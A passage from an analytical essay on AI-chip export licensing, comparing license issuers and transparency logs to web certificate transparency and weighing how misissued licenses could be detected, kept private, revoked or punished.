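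Some bad licenses would be easy to catch. A program could flag the engineer's test license from the earlier example within seconds, because it listed an all-zero ID and allowed 1,800 years of computing. The reseller's licenses would look normal to a stranger, but anyone with the list of approved chips could see that some of the chips weren't on it. Bad licenses from the large customer with its own key would be hard to catch, because they would list the right chips and ordinary allowances, and the log wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

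An approved chip that crosses a border also keeps its old ID, so its renewals look normal. Inspectors could draw IDs from the log at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If 5% of a company's licensed chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The visit would have to be unannounced, because a company that knew the date might bring the missing chips back for the day. Rehman makes a similar objection to the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits, which a company can prepare for if it knows the date.

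Forensics would still be useful. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At that scale, authorities will seize some. With a complete log, they could look up a seized chip, see when the issuer licensed it, and pull every license issued to the same applicant. Google used the certificate logs in much this way to find test certificates that Symantec's own review had missed.

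### Keeping customers' secrets

A log of chip IDs and dates would reveal how many chips each company runs, and perhaps when it starts a big training run. Companies would object, and so might the governments that buy from them.

Hashing the chip IDs probably wouldn't hide them well enough, because if the IDs follow a pattern, anyone can hash every possible ID and compare the results. Valsorda had this problem with email addresses and used a verifiable random function. It works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute, but anyone can check the result. A license issuer could log that value in place of the chip's ID and give each owner the values for its own chips. But a chip's value would never change, so outsiders could still track each chip's weekly renewals without knowing its ID.

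Putting a random number in each license would hide more, because two log entries for the same chip would look unrelated. The issuer would log a hash of the chip's ID, the owner and the random number. The chip would recompute the entry using the number in its license, and an auditor would get the numbers from the issuer. If the issuer claimed to have lost one, the auditor should treat the entry as malicious. Valsorda notes of the key directory that losing the original looks exactly like hiding a malicious entry.

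Google objected to hiding names in certificate logs because attackers would hide theirs too, and the same objection applies to chip licenses. Ayer, working independently, exposed CrossCert by searching public certificates for the word "test", which nobody could do in a log of hashes. A reasonable compromise might be to publish each license's allowance and the office that signed it, but hide the chip and its owner. Outsiders could then catch an absurd allowance or an office that suddenly signed three times as many licenses, and appointed auditors could check the rest.

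(Cryptographers have looked at a related problem. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes a way to prove that a log left out an entry it had promised to add, without revealing the entry. That would be useful if chips accepted promises, but a chip that demands proof of inclusion has much less need of it.)

### Logs that already work this way

The ArmoredWitness, a small open-source computer that serves as a cosigner, is the closest existing device to a chip that checks a log. ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* explains that the bootloader launches the operating system only if a stored bundle proves that this exact firmware is in a public log. The operating system then checks the application the same way. Neither check needs a network connection. The device also stores in protected memory the highest version number it has run, and halts if somebody loads an older version.

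The chip-side check is practical, at least on a small scale, since Transparency.dev counted 15 of the devices in the hands of trusted custodians. Unlike a smuggler running a data center, the custodians want the check to work. The designers also admit that they could have a secret version of their factory tool that installs firmware without the checks, so they supply another tool that lets a custodian extract the firmware and compare it with the log. A smuggler would benefit from a chip whose check didn't work and would have no reason to make that comparison, so somebody would have to inspect AI chips before sale.

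General-purpose software for this is less mature. The library *boot-transparency* (2026) is meant to let a bootloader verify log proofs without a network, but its January release carries a warning that it contains "incomplete and non-working code".

Software developers rely on log proofs at a much larger scale. When a programmer downloads a module for the Go language, the standard tool verifies that the module's hash is in a log that Google runs, and the module's developers don't have to do anything. Valsorda recommends this log as a better model than Certificate Transparency because the tool checks real inclusion proofs for every module it downloads.

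Google's log for its Pixel phones relies on owners to check their own phones. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) says the log would flag unofficial images even if someone compromised a signing key. But according to the *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer, install several developer tools and run a verification program. Presumably few people do. The design may still deter an attacker who can't tell which owners will check, but it would be close to useless for chip licenses, because there the owner is the suspect.

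Apple made the check automatic for some AI features that send requests from a phone to Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts a request only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it. An administrator who wanted to copy users' requests would have to alter the software and list the altered version in the log before phones would send it requests.

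Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested this system as outsiders and report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that researchers can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and confirm that they match. Apple's servers also behaved differently from its documents. They accepted a supposedly one-time token between two and five times. They also processed requests after the researchers had blanked out the signature on another token, although Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature. The researchers could not bypass the whole login process this way. Still, a rule that each chip license works only once could fail the same way, and the log of licenses would show nothing wrong.

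Google runs a comparable service and hired the security firm NCC Group to review it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) spent 100 person-days on the review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, and concluded that the service gives users strong protection against a rogue administrator. One of its defenses is an internal log of approved software. But Google as an organization could still extract users' data, and the reviewers saw no practical way to prevent that. Google has since begun to publish hashes of its programs too. A license issuer with only an internal log could likewise catch a dishonest employee but not its own management.

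Public cosigners are still few. Transparency.dev says Google's team is still preparing its production service, while Sigsum has released its first ready-made list of production logs and cosigners. A chip also has to keep working after the organizations on its list are gone. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says that Sigstore will eventually shut down its 2025 log in favor of a newer one, and strongly advises against hardcoding the log's address anywhere that is hard to update. A log's key built into a circuit would be extremely hard to update.

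### Punishing the only issuer

Chrome could stop trusting Symantec because site owners could buy certificates elsewhere. If chips accept licenses from only one issuer, removing that issuer's key would stop every lawful owner's chips once their current allowances ran out.

Computer makers already face a version of this problem. Intel's Boot Guard feature stops a computer from running firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, and the manufacturer fuses the matching public key into the chipset. In 2023, private keys for Boot Guard leaked from the computer maker MSI (Help Net Security, *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, 2023). Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* reported that the leak affected 116 products. Mozilla could stop trusting DigiNotar, but nobody could make those computers stop trusting the leaked key, because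 it was the only one they trusted.

In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker's role would be closest to a browser maker's, since it could remove the regulator's key in an update. But the same government might also control the chipmaker's exports, which would make the chipmaker unlikely to punish the regulator. In the 2025 design, the key is part of the circuit, so nobody could remove it. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the private key would make the chips permanently useless, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several widely separated places.

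A chipmaker could build in keys for several competing issuers, each with a fuse that disables it. It could then drop one issuer, and chip owners would get their licenses from another. But a smuggler would need only one careless issuer, just as any authority in the root store could issue a certificate for google.com. Requiring several signatures on each license avoids this weakness, and a group of six governments could expel one and still have enough members to sign. The log would still be needed, because all the signers might approve the same false application.

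The remaining penalties mostly have to leave the issuer in place or replace it without a gap.

| Measure | What the chip needs before sale | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Short licenses | A secure meter, plus random numbers or spare one-way memory | The issuer, by refusing to renew |
| Blocking one license | Software that demands a recent signed block list | The issuer or the chipmaker |
| New key with a cutoff | Replaceable keys, protection against old firmware, log checks | The chipmaker, probably under government order |
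| Allowlist of old licenses | The same, plus room for a fingerprint of the list | The chipmaker and the new issuer |
| Fines and prosecution | Nothing, though logs would supply evidence | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |

#### Short terms and block lists

Short licenses would serve much of the purpose that revocation was meant to serve on the web. If an insider licenses the wrong chips for a week, a colleague who discovers it only has to refuse the next renewal. If each license uses up a fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years could accept only one license every 18 days. Using random numbers instead removes that limit, and Petrie then suggests terms of days, long enough for an owner to restore a broken connection.

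Short license terms don't help if the issuer's managers ordered the misissuance, because the same managers would have to refuse renewal. Short terms also let a signer do harm by withholding approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips whose operating rules expire unless several countries approve new ones. If negotiations failed, all the chips would lock down. A country that had secretly bypassed the checks on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

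Under one option in the proposal, a single approver could extend the old rules in such a dispute. This keeps lawful chips running, but a device on an extension can't detect that the other approvers have since agreed on new rules. An owner could claim to have lost some chips and run them on extensions in a secret data center. If chip licenses had this fallback, one dishonest signer could extend them alone, which joint signing is supposed to prevent.

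Blocking a single license is much less promising than blocking a certificate. Google can push Chrome's block list to users because they want it, but a smuggler won't deliver a list that disables the smuggler's own chips. The issuer could require each new license to arrive with the latest list. That would stop a customer from using stockpiled licenses, since loading them would require a new list. But a chip already running on a license with an enormous allowance wouldn't need to load anything, so an upper limit on allowances, fixed before sale, is a better defense.

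#### Replacing the key

If an insider has misused the issuer's key badly enough, the chipmaker could distribute firmware with a new key. To let lawful owners keep using their existing licenses, the chip could still accept those signed with the old key if their log entries were dated by cosigners before a cutoff time $T$. Chrome does this with certificates, and it would work on a chip with no clock because the chip only compares the cosigners' date with $T$. To backdate a license, an insider would need a quorum of cosigners to sign a false date.

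A log also makes an allowlist very small. Browser makers had to list CNNIC's certificates one by one, but a chip's new firmware could carry just the root of the old log's final tree, which is 32 bytes however many licenses the tree contains. The owner would supply a proof that each license is in the tree. Any bad license already in the tree would also be on the allowlist, but the new issuer could build another tree without the suspicious entries and send owners new proofs. This would matter mainly in Petrie's 2024 design, where owners can hold a stock of unused licenses; with fresh random numbers, there is almost nothing to list.

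The hard part is getting the new firmware onto the chips. Petrie suggests that governments could compel updates, or that companies could make them a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, with each chip providing signed evidence of its firmware version. These measures would work on ordinary customers, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose. If the insider had kept a copy of the old private key, smuggled chips with old firmware would indefinitely accept licenses signed with it.

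*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same problem with voluntary updates in general. It proposes that several parties approve each update. A signature proves that a signer approved something, but proving that the signer approved nothing else would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. After an insider case, an issuer would need to establish whether there were other secret licenses, and could do so only if its chips had refused unlogged licenses from the start.

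Key replacement has a precedent in Nvidia's H100, whose product brief, quoted by Petrie, lists "key revocation" among the protections for the chip's firmware. Extending it to license keys would be a design choice. But if the protection itself were faulty, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the remedy might be to replace millions of expensive chips.

Chipmakers may not be eager to build any of this. Nvidia's representatives never put in writing what they had told Foster about the feasibility of tracking chips, according to Newsroom America. Chipmakers would have even more reason to resist replacing keys, because a botched replacement could idle a customer's whole data center, while tracking leaves the chip running. Petrie thinks companies might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers they currently can't supply, which seems the most likely way to motivate them.

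#### Fines and criminal law

Governments can impose legal penalties that browser makers could not. Mozilla could ruin a certificate authority's business, but it could not fine anyone or send a manager to prison. A government could revoke the export privileges of a reseller that licensed smuggled chips, and it could prosecute an official who took a bribe to sign a license.

In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and advanced AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an account of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is some evidence that the government wants to prosecute smuggling, at least by private traders. Governments may be less willing to expose their own licensing offices, and they may be unable to punish resellers abroad.

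Criminal cases would also be difficult because, as with web certificates, a log proves that the issuer's key signed a license but not which employee caused it or why. Symantec's staff said they had been testing, and an official who approved a smuggler's application could say that the paperwork looked genuine. Prosecutors would need the issuer's internal records, which the insider may have filled in. Fining the organization is easier because, if the law allows it, a regulator can do so without proving that anyone meant harm. But if the issuer is a government agency, the fine only moves money from one part of the government to another.

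### How good a guide is the web?

One reason to use the precedent is that browsers and chips share a similar weakness. Both accept a valid signature, and neither can detect whether anybody did the checks behind it. Trustwave's contract and site inspection and Symantec's written policy all failed to stop misissuance, and an agency issuing chip licenses might well adopt the same safeguards. Repairs on the web were also slow. Google's engineers published the standard for certificate logs in 2013, and Firefox didn't enforce logging until 2025. Browsers update themselves, but a chip that leaves the factory without the circuits to check a log may run for years without them, so its designers need the lesson more than browser makers did.

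The case against expecting the web's methods to work for chip licenses starts with the chip's owner. A smuggler wants the chip to accept a false license and can attack it with lasers and probes, whereas a Firefox user wants the browser to reject a false certificate. The companies that were best at detecting false certificates also had their own interests to protect. Google found certificates for its own domains, controlled a browser that could report them, and had the market power to punish the authority. Nobody in chip licensing would combine those roles. The most likely issuer is a government, and no company has ever withdrawn trust from its own government's regulator as Chrome did from Symantec.

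Insiders could also make more money from unauthorized chip licenses than from unauthorized web certificates. Most of the web cases came from carelessness or from trying to make things easier for a customer, and none of the test certificates is known to have made anyone rich. If $2.5 billion worth of servers can depend on a set of signatures, smugglers can afford very large bribes. Rules that were barely adequate for testers at Symantec could be much too weak for a licensing office.

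Web certificates seem to be a sound precedent for designing the log, but a fairly poor one for responding to a bad entry. Designers who copied the web closely would put great effort into spotting a single false license, although one chip can do little harm. They might also overlook that an issuer that fails badly can be dropped only if the chip maker built in a replacement issuer before selling the first chip.
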